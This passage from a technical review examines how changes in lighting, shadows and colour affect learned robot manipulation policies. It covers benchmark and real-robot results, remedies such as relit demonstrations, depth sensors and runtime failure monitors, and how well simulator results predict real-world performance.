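In a home, the light may change after someone has knocked the camera. Fei and colleagues tested such pairs of changes with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials per condition. When only the light changed, the policy succeeded in 82.1% of trials, about 85% of its normal rate of 97.1%. The expected rates in the table show how often it would succeed if changed light reduced its success rate by the same proportion when a second change was present.

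| Second change | Success with that change alone | Expected with changed light too | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 57.3% | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Blur, fog or distortion | 71.5% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| New background | 85.8% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Rearranged objects | 71.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 39.1% | 33.1% | 29.7% |

All five pairs did more harm than independent effects would produce, but in Fei and colleagues' significance test, only the combinations with a moved camera and with blur were clearly worse. That test is cautious because it counts only successes. A rough calculation that also counts failures gives a margin of about 3 points for each gap between expected and observed results. All five gaps exceed that margin, two of them barely.

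Images from a dim room can be both dark and blurred, so a policy that passes separate lighting and blur tests could still do worse than expected in the evening.

The version of *LIBERO-Plus* presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, contains the same results for combined changes and adds a test in which a real robot picks up cookies. Success fell from 66.7% to between 26.7% and 46.7% under six kinds of change, but lighting was not one of them, so the benchmark's lighting results still come only from simulation.

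### Dimming on real robots

The robot that lost the least performance after a large drop in room light barely depends on that light. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, trained an arm on five tasks, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button, with ten demonstrations of each. They then reduced the light from about 300 lx to 27 lx, measured with a phone app, which is an elevenfold drop and almost the same as in Cowling's study. The robot succeeded in 49 of 50 trials before the change and 46 of 50 after.

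This policy receives the robot's joint positions and a point cloud (a set of points in space that a depth camera has measured), but no colour images. The camera projects its own infrared pattern to help measure distance, so it can work in a dark room. The result is good evidence for this kind of sensor, but little evidence about policies that rely on ordinary cameras.

All three additional failures occurred in one task, pushing a cylinder across a line, where successes fell from ten to seven. Three failures spread at random over the 50 trials would all land in the same task only about 3% of the time, so this task may be more sensitive to dim light than the others, although ten trials are too few to be confident. As in the other tests, a new camera view caused many more failures than dim light did. With the camera rotated about 13°, the robot succeeded in only 11 of 50 trials.

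Robots with ordinary cameras have had more mixed results. With automatic exposure on, Cowling's four policies had one fewer success in 40 trials. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* tested a small policy on two tasks in normal and dim light. In dim light, the policy's successes at placing a pear on a plate fell from 12 to 10 in 20 trials, and its successes at fitting a square nut over a peg fell from 17 to 11 in 20 trials. Across both tasks, successes fell from 29 to 21 in 40 trials, a drop of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21 points.

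Success rates fell much further in other tests. In dimmed light, the policies of Jin and colleagues and of Sharma and colleagues succeeded a third to 71% less often.

The camera may account for part of this disagreement. Automatic exposure kept Cowling's images bright, while Jin and colleagues calibrated their main camera's exposure for the normal lighting. The KTH team reports neither a lux value for its dim setting nor the camera's exposure mode, so its milder result could reflect a smaller drop in light or a camera that compensated for it. Without the light level and exposure mode, it is hard to interpret a claim that a robot works in dim light.

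### Side light, shadows and colour

The KTH team's experiment gives the clearest evidence that the direction and colour of light can matter more than its strength. The policy combined a ResNet-18 image encoder with a small network that produced the movements, and it used images from a single camera mounted off the arm. The team trained it on 200 demonstrations per task under white light.

The KTH team then tested six new kinds of light from a programmable lamp panel. Three were meant to resemble everyday conditions: a dim light, a side light that cast strong shadows, and a blue highlight on one part of the scene. The other three were pure red, green and blue light at 4,600 lx, about nine times the recommended level for an office desk.

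The table compares three ways of training the policy. Each percentage is based on 20 trials. The first percentage in each cell is for the pear and the second is for the nut.

| Lighting | Standard training | With colour jitter | With relit demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, as in training | 60%, 85% | not tested | not tested |
| Dim | 50%, 55% | 10%, 45% | 40%, 80% |
| Side light | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 40% |
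| Blue highlight | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 20%, 45% |
| Red | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Green | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% |
| Blue | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 5%, 0% |

With standard training, the robot failed all 40 trials under side light. It never reached the area of the object, which it had reached in 39 of 40 trials in dim light. It often moved straight to the plate or the peg without touching the object. Like Jin and colleagues' robot, it continued with a later part of the task after an earlier part had failed.

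The results under pure colours are harder to interpret because the light was extremely bright as well as strongly coloured, and the plastic pear and plate reflected it strongly. A household lamp would rarely create these conditions. The trials with side light and the blue highlight were closer to the lighting in ordinary rooms.

Two other teams compared dimming with a change in the light's direction or colour on the same robot. Jin and colleagues changed the direction by halving the brightness of the right-hand lamps only, and the colour by halving the blue part of the light. Sharma and colleagues changed the direction by adding a bulb that cast shadows. The next table shows their results beside those of the KTH team's standard policy.

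| Test | Normal | Dimmed | New direction or shadows | New colour | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH team, pear | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| KTH team, nut | 85% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Jin and colleagues, cubes | 70% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20 |
| Sharma and colleagues, Qwen3.5 encoder | 36% | 24% | 22% | not tested | 36 |
| Sharma and colleagues, MVP encoder | 52% | 17% | 6% | not tested | 36 |
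| Sharma and colleagues, CAIP encoder | 81% | 43% | 51% | not tested | 36 |

A new light direction or new shadows did more harm than dimming in five of the six rows, but outside the KTH experiment the differences are small enough to be chance. The comparison from Jin and colleagues is still informative, because halving the lamps on one side removes less light than halving all of them, yet it did at least as much damage. A policy sensitive only to the amount of light should have handled the smaller reduction more easily.

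The evidence on colour is less consistent. Pure colours and the blue highlight stopped the KTH policy completely, while a moderate colour shift had the mildest effect of the three changes Jin and colleagues tested. The effect probably depends more on how strong the colour is than on whether it changes.

Shadows, changes in light direction and strongly coloured light tend to harm policies more than dimming does, particularly when the camera can compensate for the lower light. Dimming can still do severe harm when the camera's exposure is fixed.

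Most of these real-robot tests used policies much smaller than current VLAs. A policy that fails all 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%. A larger policy with a wrist camera might do better under side light, but the dim-room tests of such policies can't show whether it would.

### Training on relit demonstrations

The KTH team also tried to prepare the policy for the new light. The simplest method was colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images. Like other pixel edits, it can't add new shadows. Under side light, the robot reached the area of the object in 9 of 40 trials with colour jitter and in none without it, but it still completed no task. In dim light, the policy completed 11 of 40 trials with colour jitter and 21 without it.

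The team's own method, called RoLight, relights existing demonstrations in three steps:

1. A program estimates the shape and material of everything in the first image of a recording, such as how far away each surface is, what colour it has and how rough it is.
2. From these estimates, it computes how the same image would look under a different light.
3. A video model carries the new lighting through the rest of the recording. The robot's recorded movements stay the same.

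The first step takes about 10 minutes per recording, and each new version then takes about 20 seconds. The team relit each of ten recordings in six ways and added the resulting 60 to the original 200.

With this training, the robot fitted the nut in 8 of 20 trials under side light and 9 of 20 with the blue highlight, compared with none under standard training. Under side light it reached the nut in 18 of the 20 trials, so most failures happened after that point. The gripper often hovered open just above the object and never closed. The pear task showed no improvement under side light.

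The comparison favours the relit recordings because the KTH team made them to match the six test conditions, using estimates of each test light from images. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can partly adapt to lighting known in advance. It doesn't test unmeasured lighting, and the team states that it did not aim for a policy that works under all lighting.

The program stored each light as a coarse map of 32 by 16 points, which spread the light out and made shadows weaker than real ones. This may explain why side light and the intense colours remained difficult.

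Training on poorly relit images can make a policy perform worse than training without relighting. The team also relit the ten recordings with IC-Light, a program that relights each image separately from a written description of the light. Its results flickered more from one image to the next and preserved less of the scene's structure. A policy trained with these recordings completed no task under any of the six lights, and in dim light it did much worse than the policy with standard training.

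Adding more relit demonstrations didn't clearly help. Under red light, the robot reached the nut in 9 of 10 trials with 10 relit demonstrations and in all 10 trials with 100. The material estimates seemed to matter more. In dim light, the policy fitted the nut in 8 of 10 trials with the full material estimates, but in none when the team replaced either the estimated surface colours or the estimated roughness with a constant value.

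## What makes a policy withstand lighting changes

Relighting demonstrations is one of several ways to prepare a robot for unfamiliar light. Engineers can also make simpler changes to the training images, record in more places, change what the network learns to predict, add a lamp or another sensor, or have the robot detect when something is wrong. Each method mainly helps with certain kinds of lighting change.

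| Remedy | Lighting changes it can address | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes in training | Dimming, brightening, colour casts | Almost free, but creates no new shadows |
| Simulated or relit lamps | Shadows and highlights as well | Hours of computing, inaccurate rendering |
| More varied recordings | Whatever light the recordings contain | Staff time in many places |
| Training on masks or noisy images | Changes in how surfaces look | Extra preparation, possible loss of detail |
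| Depth sensor | Darkness and colour casts | No colour, trouble with sun and shiny objects |
| Lamp on the robot | Darkness, deep shadows | Power, reflections |
| Runtime monitor | Any change that it detects | Missed and false alarms |

### Random changes to the pixels

The easiest remedy is photometric augmentation, a family of random image changes that includes colour jitter. The white cup might have a pixel value of 180 in one copy of an image, 120 in another and 220 in a third. Every copy keeps the operator's recorded movement as the correct answer, so the policy learns to ignore overall brightness.

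These changes apply one function to every pixel value, so, like the pixel edits in perturbation tests, they can't move a shadow. If a bare table top has a value of 140 everywhere, all of it gets the same new value. A shadow that moved onto the table would leave part of it at 140 and darken the rest to perhaps 70.

Even for dimming and colour, the measured gains are small. In *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, the robot performed worse in dim light with colour jitter and completed no tasks under side light. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, added random brightness and white balance to simulated training data that already varied in texture, light strength and light colour. Success in scenes with an unfamiliar appearance rose by 1.9 percentage points (90% interval −1 to +5).

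Training on random disturbances can also make a policy less robust. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 on randomly chosen disturbances of many kinds, its success rate fell from 94.3% to 89.0% under changed simulated lamps and from 61.7% to 54.0% under random changes to the image's colours. They suspect that the policy adapted too closely to a few easy disturbances.

Varying the background in training images may also help a policy withstand lighting changes. *RoboAug* (2026) tested ten real-robot tasks under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions. On one task, its policy succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 30% for an older augmentation method, although its training images contained no artificial lighting changes. The method combines new backgrounds with a training step that contrasts regions of the image, which may make the policy rely less on irrelevant pixels. These success rates come from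 the paper's own example task, so the average gain may well be smaller.

Yang and colleagues built tolerance to brightness changes into the network. Their encoder, CARROT, makes copies of each image, with brightness shifted in equal steps around a loop from black to white and back, and applies the same filters to every copy. If the whole image darkens by one step, the copies stay the same but their order changes. At each location, the encoder keeps the strongest response across the copies, so their order doesn't matter and the policy receives the same features.

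The match is exact only if the image darkens by a whole number of steps and no pixel value goes past the end of the scale, so it isn't exact when a shadow moves. Even so, CARROT had the highest average success rate in every test with changed light, including one on a real robot in dimmer side light, and it did as well as ordinary Diffusion Policy on normal images.

### Lamps that cast new shadows

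A policy needs training images that contain moved shadows to learn about them. Simulation can supply these images, but the term "randomised lighting" covers very different methods. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) renders training images with lamps of random colour and strength. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) instead rescales and offsets the colours of its virtual scene and adds noise. That imitates overall changes in brightness and contrast but, like pixel changes, does not show the policy moved shadows.

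*RoHIL* greatly improved success under changed lighting by relighting real recordings. It started with HIL-SERL, in which a robot learns by trial and error while a person steps in to correct it. Policies trained this way were nearly perfect at their own workbench but often failed under other lighting. The team relit every recording in four ways, kept the recorded movements and rewards, and continued training without the robot. The tasks were inserting a memory module, inserting a USB plug, handling a circuit breaker and wiping a table. At a lighting change of 60% on the team's own scale, success rates rose from 13–50% to 83–100% across the tasks, with 60 trials per task.

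The main difficulty was keeping the policy from forgetting how to work under its original light. In the USB task, after further training on only relit recordings, the policy succeeded 33% of the time under its original light and 57% under the new one. Mixing the original recordings back in raised these rates to 77% and 67%. Both reached 100% when the team also penalised the network for drifting from its earlier features and movements on good demonstrations. A manufacturer that updates a robot for dark kitchens should therefore test it again in bright ones.

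Jin and colleagues mixed raw images to simulate new lighting without estimating shapes or materials, turning 2,800 real recordings into 196,000 mixed ones. Across three tasks, policies trained on the mixed recordings succeeded in 65%, 80% and 25% of trials, compared with 70%, 95% and 35% for policies trained on real recordings under the same light. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials, so the differences could be due to chance.

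These mixtures contain real shadows, but only from the lamp positions that the team recorded. Mixing a left lamp with a right lamp gives two shadows of varying strength, never the single shadow that a lamp between them would cast. The method also needs a robot that can repeat a movement exactly, and someone has to check whether any objects slipped.

### Training on the most harmful disturbance

Guo and colleagues wanted a policy to choose the same movement whether or not something disturbs its input. Their method, RobustVLA, continues the training of an existing VLA with two extra terms. In simplified form, it minimises

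$$\ell(o,a)+\ell(\omega(o),a)+\ell(o,a+\delta)$$

where $\ell$ is the policy's prediction error, $o$ the normal observation and $a$ the operator's movement. In the middle term, $\omega$ is a disturbance such as changed light, image noise or a reworded instruction, and the correct movement stays the same. In the last term, $\delta$ is a small change to the movement itself, chosen to cause as much error as possible.

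At each training step, the software picks the disturbance with the highest score:

$$r(\omega)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_\omega}}$$

Here $r(\omega)$ is the extra error the disturbance has caused, $n$ is the number of steps so far, $n_\omega$ is how often the software has used this disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Disturbances that cause a lot of extra error score higher, but so do those the software has rarely used, so it tries them too.

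In simulation, π0 already succeeded 94.3% of the time under changed lighting, so RobustVLA had little room to improve and reached 95.6%. With random colour changes, success rose from 61.7% to 69.5%. The improvement was far larger for image noise, from 51.4% to 93.8%. That could matter in dim rooms, where a camera's higher gain makes its images grainy, although real sensor noise may differ from the simulated noise. Success without any disturbance hardly changed, and the finished policy runs about as fast as π0. Training takes more computation, because each step processes disturbed examples as well as normal ones.

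Guo and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare this method with recording more demonstrations. The task was to pick up a blue bowl from a blue plate. Both policies always succeeded when there were no disturbances. The table shows their success rates with disturbances, each based on what amounts to 40 trials.

| Demonstrations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 60% | 92.5% |
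| 100 | 65% | 95% |

With a quarter of the demonstrations, RobustVLA did much better than π0, but the figures combine four kinds of disturbance: changed surroundings, camera faults, motor errors and garbled instructions. The only lighting change was an added neon lamp, which was just part of the changed surroundings, so the gain in tolerance to light could be much larger or smaller than the gain in the table. Many of the disturbances were also of types used to train RobustVLA.

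### Will more data be enough?

Some researchers expect lighting problems to disappear as policies learn from more data, and good evidence supports them. Xie and colleagues' policy, trained on an unusually large set of demonstrations, lost little performance under new lighting, and random simulated lighting hardly affected π0.5 in two separate tests. A plausible explanation is that when recordings come from hundreds of rooms, no particular shadow reliably predicts the operator's movement, so the object being handled, such as a cup, becomes the better cue.

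But the number of demonstrations alone poorly predicts how well a policy withstands lighting changes. OpenVLA learned from far more demonstrations than Xie and colleagues' policy and still failed almost every *LIBERO-Plus* task with changed light. π0, trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings, lost less than two points under Guo and colleagues' simulated lamps. In *Mask World Model*, however, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) brightened or dimmed the room around a real robot without rearranging the objects, and π0's success rate fell from 38.8% to 17.5%.

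Fine-tuning may explain part of this. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded under the same conditions. A buyer's robot may go through similar training, and the *RoHIL* results show how quickly a policy can lose an ability that its latest training data don't cover.

Average results can also obscure rare failures, as the search for the lighting in which π0.5 performed worst showed. Training data cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, such as a white cup in an overexposed patch of sun.

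More data will probably keep reducing the typical loss from lighting changes, especially if the recordings also vary in light. The evidence doesn't support the claim that scale alone will solve the problem. None of the experiments above tested that claim directly. To do so, researchers would have to train the same policy on recordings from more and more homes, adapt each version in the same way, and then change only the light.

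### Teaching the network to ignore appearance

Handling a cup requires information about its position much more than its brightness. Several methods therefore remove appearance information from the network's inputs or from what it learns to predict.

Lou and colleagues train a network to predict how segmentation masks will change over the next moments. These masks are images that mark only which pixels belong to the arm and to each relevant object. In a second stage, the network learns to choose movements from the same internal features. A separate program draws the masks for the training videos, but the finished robot needs only its ordinary cameras.

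The tests covered four tasks, including pouring water and shelving a book, with 80 trials per policy and condition. GE-ACT, in the last row, also predicts the future but learns from ordinary colour video.

| Policy | Normal light | Brighter or dimmer | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask World Model | 67.5% | 56.3% | 83% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 17.5% | 45% |
| GE-ACT | 23.8% | 18.8% | 79% |

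Mask World Model was clearly the best policy under changed light, but much of its advantage was already present in normal light. It is harder to tell whether the masks made it less sensitive to light, because GE-ACT kept almost the same share of its success without them. The lighting change did not include moved lamps or shadows. Mask World Model also still takes ordinary images as input, so a dark or clipped image can still cause errors.

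Some systems use masks while the robot is working. In *VLBiMan*, Zhou and Jia (2025) locate objects with a segmentation program and a stereo camera, then adapt a single demonstration to the objects' new positions. They assume that the segmentation tolerates changes in light. If it fails to find a cup in a dark corner, the planned movement will be wrong even if the rest of the system works well.

Hu, Rui and colleagues (2024), in *Stem-OB*, blur out appearance with the help of an image generator. Such a generator turns noise into a picture in many small steps. Stem-OB runs part of this process backwards on each training image:

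$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the generator's internal version of the image, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from near 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows. Fine differences such as texture disappear into the noise before large ones such as the outline of a cup. The policy trains on these altered images but receives normal ones when it runs.

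Stem-OB's performance depends heavily on the number of steps. In a simulated task of picking up a cube, success across changed backgrounds and lighting was 9% without the method, 28% after 10 of 50 steps and 8% after 25, by which point the noise had probably hidden the cube as well. On a real robot, Stem-OB improved average success by 22 percentage points over the best alternative. Those tests combined warm or cool light with new tablecloths or objects, so the share of the gain due to lighting is unknown. In a plainer simulator with little texture, the method brought no consistent gain.

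Preparing an image takes about 0.2 seconds, so preparing all the images in one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks would take between four and eight hours of computing. The method adds no delay while the robot runs.

### Depth sensors

A policy can also work without colour images. The arm that Shang and colleagues tested used only depth and joint positions, and it worked well in a dark room. Colour casts shouldn't affect such a robot much either, but it couldn't tell a red beanbag from a blue one. Yang and colleagues point out that adding colour images back also makes the policy sensitive to light again.

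Depth cameras also have lighting problems. Direct sunlight contains enough infrared to drown out the pattern that many of them project. Polished metal reflects the pattern away from the camera and glass lets most of it through, so saucepans and drinking glasses show up as holes or false distances. In the *NavTrust* navigation tests, one system never succeeded when its depth measurements were noisy.

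A depth camera that projects its own light works best in the dark and worst in the sun, while a colour camera needs light, so each can compensate where the other does poorly. But training has to include cases where either camera's input is missing or wrong. Otherwise, the policy may come to depend on one camera and fail when that camera does.

### Lamps and cameras on the robot

A lamp on the robot reduces the differences in brightness between rooms. If it adds 200 lx at the work surface, a living room at 30 lx and a laboratory bench at 500 lx become 230 and 700 lx, so a 17-fold difference shrinks to threefold. The lamp also lightens shadows. If a room lamp gives 500 lx on the open table and 50 lx in a shadow, the ratio falls from 10:1 to less than 3:1. The same lamp would make no noticeable difference against a patch of direct sun, which can reach 100,000 lx.

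*Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* measured how well software could track small visual features from one image to the next as a four-legged robot walked through a dark, 66-metre drainage pipe. With automatic exposure and no lamp, the software followed a feature for 2.3 images on average. A lamp at full power raised this to 4.7. When software chose the lamp's strength and the shutter time together, the average was 6.9, and the shutter time was about half as long as without the lamp, which reduces motion blur.

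The lamp drew up to 50 of the 150 watts the robot can supply. At full power it also reflected off the wet walls and turned the images greenish. Each adjustment took at least 20 seconds, which is too slow for sudden changes such as someone opening the curtains. The experiment measured feature tracking and involved no grasping. A lamp on a moving arm would also cast moving shadows, so the demonstrations should be recorded with the lamp in use.

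Better cameras can capture a wider range of light within a scene. Jin and colleagues got raw 16-bit images from a common robot camera. These images keep finer differences in brightness than the usual 8-bit images, and software can adjust their exposure afterwards. The processing required special firmware and a calibration before each session. Jin and colleagues used the raw images to create training data, but their policies still received ordinary images, so the results don't show what a policy would gain from the extra range.

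### Noticing that something is wrong

No remedy covers every kind of light, so a robot also needs a way to detect conditions it can't handle. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots outside the laboratory will inevitably meet situations that make their behaviour unreliable, even as policies improve. A runtime monitor checks the policy as it runs and raises an alarm before or during a failure.

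The simplest monitor would compare the brightness and colour of each image with the training recordings. It would catch a dark room, but it would also raise alarms for harmless changes. In Cowling's normal condition, for example, the colours differed clearly from those in training, with no measurable effect on success. The monitor might also miss a moved shadow, which may leave the average brightness and colour almost unchanged.

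*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that checks the policy's own image features for signs of an unfamiliar view. One small network with random, fixed weights turns the features into numbers, and a second is trained on a few successful runs to reproduce those numbers. Their outputs agree on familiar views but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. The monitor adds up the differences over a short period, so a brief flash shouldn't set it off. It combines this total with a measure of how uncertain the policy's planned movements are.

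The alarm threshold may not carry over to a new home. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), thresholds from normal runs worked well in simulation, even after a knock to the camera. On real robots with unfamiliar starting conditions, thresholds set for each environment worked better. Setting one requires successful runs in that environment, which a newly delivered household robot doesn't have.

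Monitors also miss many failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports on a real robot that failed 14 attempts at handling cups and succeeded in 8. The best monitor caught 8 of the 14 failures and raised one false alarm. It caught all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those four attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned about. The failures were not specific to lighting.

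With so few attempts, the true share of successful runs that trigger an alarm could be anywhere from below 1% to about half. If the measured rates are accurate, a robot that attempts 20 tasks a day and fails at two would raise about one correct alarm and two false ones each day, and its owner might soon start to ignore the alarms.

After an alarm, the robot can slow down, ask for help or stop. Slowing down reduces motion blur, which is proportional to speed, but it doesn't help with a misleading shadow. In that case, asking someone to switch on another lamp may work better. Stopping is the obvious choice near a person's hand, but a robot that is pouring hot water also has to bring the kettle upright when it stops.

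## Whether laboratory results predict performance in homes

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulators and laboratories, but people will use these robots in kitchens and living rooms. A test has predictive validity if its results match how the robot later performs in use. A buyer choosing between two robots may only need the test to rank them correctly, but a manufacturer deciding whether a robot is ready for sale needs the success rate itself to be roughly accurate.

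A lighting test has to predict how much a policy's success rate falls when the light changes. A simulator could rank five policies correctly in normal light and still be wrong about which one starts missing cups in the evening. Errors can arise both when simulator results are used to predict a laboratory robot's performance and when laboratory results are used to predict performance in a home.

### Measures of agreement

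To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the two sets of success rates. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a simulator for putting two policies in the wrong order. The penalty is the gap between their real success rates:

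$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,|R_i-R_j|\,w_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of policies, $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real trials, and in 60%, 65% and 20% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, even though the simulation ranks the wrong policy first. The MMRV is only 0.07, because the two swapped policies differ by just 10 points in real trials. Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank order, is 0.5. None of the three measures detects that the simulated success rates are too low.

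### Why studies disagree about lighting

Studies differ on how harmful lighting changes are compared with other changes. Lighting was among the three most damaging factors in *THE COLOSSEUM*, but it did far less harm than a moved camera in *LIBERO-Plus*. It also had a mild effect in the real-robot tests of Xie and colleagues, where a new table texture lowered performance by 39 points. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that, of the factors tested on real robots, lighting had the smallest effect and distracting objects had the largest.

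Automatic exposure, which simulators leave out, may explain part of this, as Cowling suggests. But it can't explain why *THE COLOSSEUM* and *LIBERO-Plus* disagree, because both are simulated. Xie and colleagues found lighting to be one of the easier factors both in their simulator and on their robot.

The sizes of the changes probably matter more. Pumacay and colleagues turned their cameras by up to about 3° and moved them by up to 10 cm, while *LIBERO-Plus* moved its camera around the scene by 15° to 75°. In the lighting test, Pumacay and colleagues chose the red, green and blue strengths of all three lamps at random between 0 and 0.5, so the light could be dim, strongly coloured or both. Small camera movements and strong lighting changes would move lighting up the ranking even if the policies were identical.

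The two benchmarks tested different policies, though. Two of the five in *THE COLOSSEUM* combine colour and depth images into a three-dimensional model of the scene, which makes them fairly insensitive to camera position. They had no pretraining on real-world images, so unfamiliar colours remained a problem. Another used the MVP image encoder, which did badly when Sharma and colleagues added a light bulb in their real-robot tests. *LIBERO-Plus* tested VLAs with much more pretraining, many of which used a wrist camera.

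The same change in lighting can alter a robot's camera images by different amounts. *RoboLab* (2026) reports success rates of 90–100% on two basic simulated tasks under new shadows, new colour temperatures and 500-fold changes in light intensity. At a fixed exposure, a 500-fold drop would reduce a pixel value of 180 to about 11. Given these success rates, the policies probably did not receive images that dark. Other lights in the scene or the simulator's image processing may have compensated.

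*TUCO* (2026), by contrast, tested a real robot that inserts a peg into a hole. A coloured light strip around the hole cut the best policy's success rate from 82.5% to 25%. The strip also changed the ranking. Without it, a policy trained with a method called CUPID succeeded in 75% of trials, against 15% for one trained on ten real demonstrations alone. With the strip on, both succeeded in 15%. There were only 20 trials per policy under the strip, so the tie could be chance, but the CUPID policy's drop from 75% to 15% is too large for chance to explain.

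Whether lighting is a severe or a mild problem for a robot therefore depends on the lamp, the camera, the policy and the size of the other changes it is compared with.

### From simulation to a real robot

Several recent simulators rank policies well, at least under ordinary conditions. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on a real SO-101 setup and in a virtual copy of it, using the same 45 arrangements of objects. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was a language model that wrote code and called one of those policies to grasp objects. The five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real setup.

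The simulated success rates were much less accurate. Every system scored higher in simulation than in real trials, by 9 to 31 percentage points. GR00T N1.7, a VLA, succeeded in 56% of simulated trials and 24% of real ones. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the virtual one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily. Since the gap varied so much between systems, a manufacturer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

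Other simulators underestimate real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), π0 stacked dishes in 100% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones, though the simulated ranking of policies never contradicted the real one. *DREAM* (2026) also ranked three policies correctly on two tasks while underestimating their success. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its simulated success rates were off by an average of 31 points.

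Simulation can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared simulated scores for five policies with published real-robot results, and the simulated scores put eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Sometimes the real trials are too inconclusive to check a simulated ranking. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) compared two policies on five tasks, and the real results showed with confidence which policy was better on only two of them.

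Hickok kept the lighting and camera position fixed, and image brightness varied by no more than 7% over 225 real trials. That is good practice for comparing policies, but the perfect ranking therefore provides no evidence about performance under different lighting.

In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran five VLAs on nine tasks in three simulators and on a real robot, with 1,115 real trials in total. They varied the conditions, and one group of changes covered the image: blur, contrast, and the colour and condition of the light. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real-robot ranking.

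| Simulator | Image and light | Object layout | Reworded instructions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed, but its ranking under changed images was unrelated to the real one. So a simulator that is reliable for one kind of change can be useless for another. The two better figures for images are also weak evidence, because a simulator that ordered five policies at random would reach 0.6 or more about one time in six. The real ranking was uncertain too, because each policy had only 45 trials for each kind of change.

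Wang and colleagues also compared how much harm each kind of change did, scaling each policy's results from 0 for the least damaging kind to 1 for the most damaging. Image and light changes averaged 0.01 on the real robot and were also close to 0 in REALM and VLA-Arena, but they averaged 0.54 in SIMPLER. A team that relied on SIMPLER could have spent months on lighting when new objects were the bigger problem. However, blur, contrast and light shared one score, so that score could be low even if a policy had a severe weakness to shadows.

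The most direct evidence on light comes from Pumacay and colleagues. They trained one copy of the PerAct policy in simulation and another on real demonstrations, then tested each in its own setting on four tasks. The real tests used a spotlight that kept changing colour in place of the simulated lamps. Under changed light, the two copies' success rates differed by less than 5 points. Across all factors, a straight-line fit from the simulated results accounted for 61% of the variation in the real ones ($R^2$ = 0.614). For light colour alone, $R^2$ was at least 0.74.

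The data points came from different tasks, so some of the agreement between the two settings only shows that a hard task was hard in both. $R^2$ could therefore be high even if changing the lighting had no effect. PerAct also uses depth, and the real-world copy was trained on only five demonstrations per task, so the result may not carry over to a VLA that relies on colour images.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

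Researchers can darken camera images in software instead of simulating a darker room. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) did this both in simulation and on a real robot, halving every pixel value before the images reached the policy. This ensures the same change in both settings but, like any pixel edit, doesn't reproduce changes in shadows or the camera's response to a dark room.

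Research on image classifiers suggests that laboratory results may not predict performance in homes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, and others came from differences between real collections of photographs. Classifiers that withstood the artificial changes were often no better than others on the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main approach that improved performance on the natural changes, and it helped only partly.

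Robot policies could behave differently, since a policy usually works with one known camera rather than photographs from many sources. But Yang and colleagues found a similar failure on their real robot, where a program that had helped with artificially darkened images brought no benefit. A good score on edited images is a reason to test with real lamps, but it can't replace that test.

### How much light homes have

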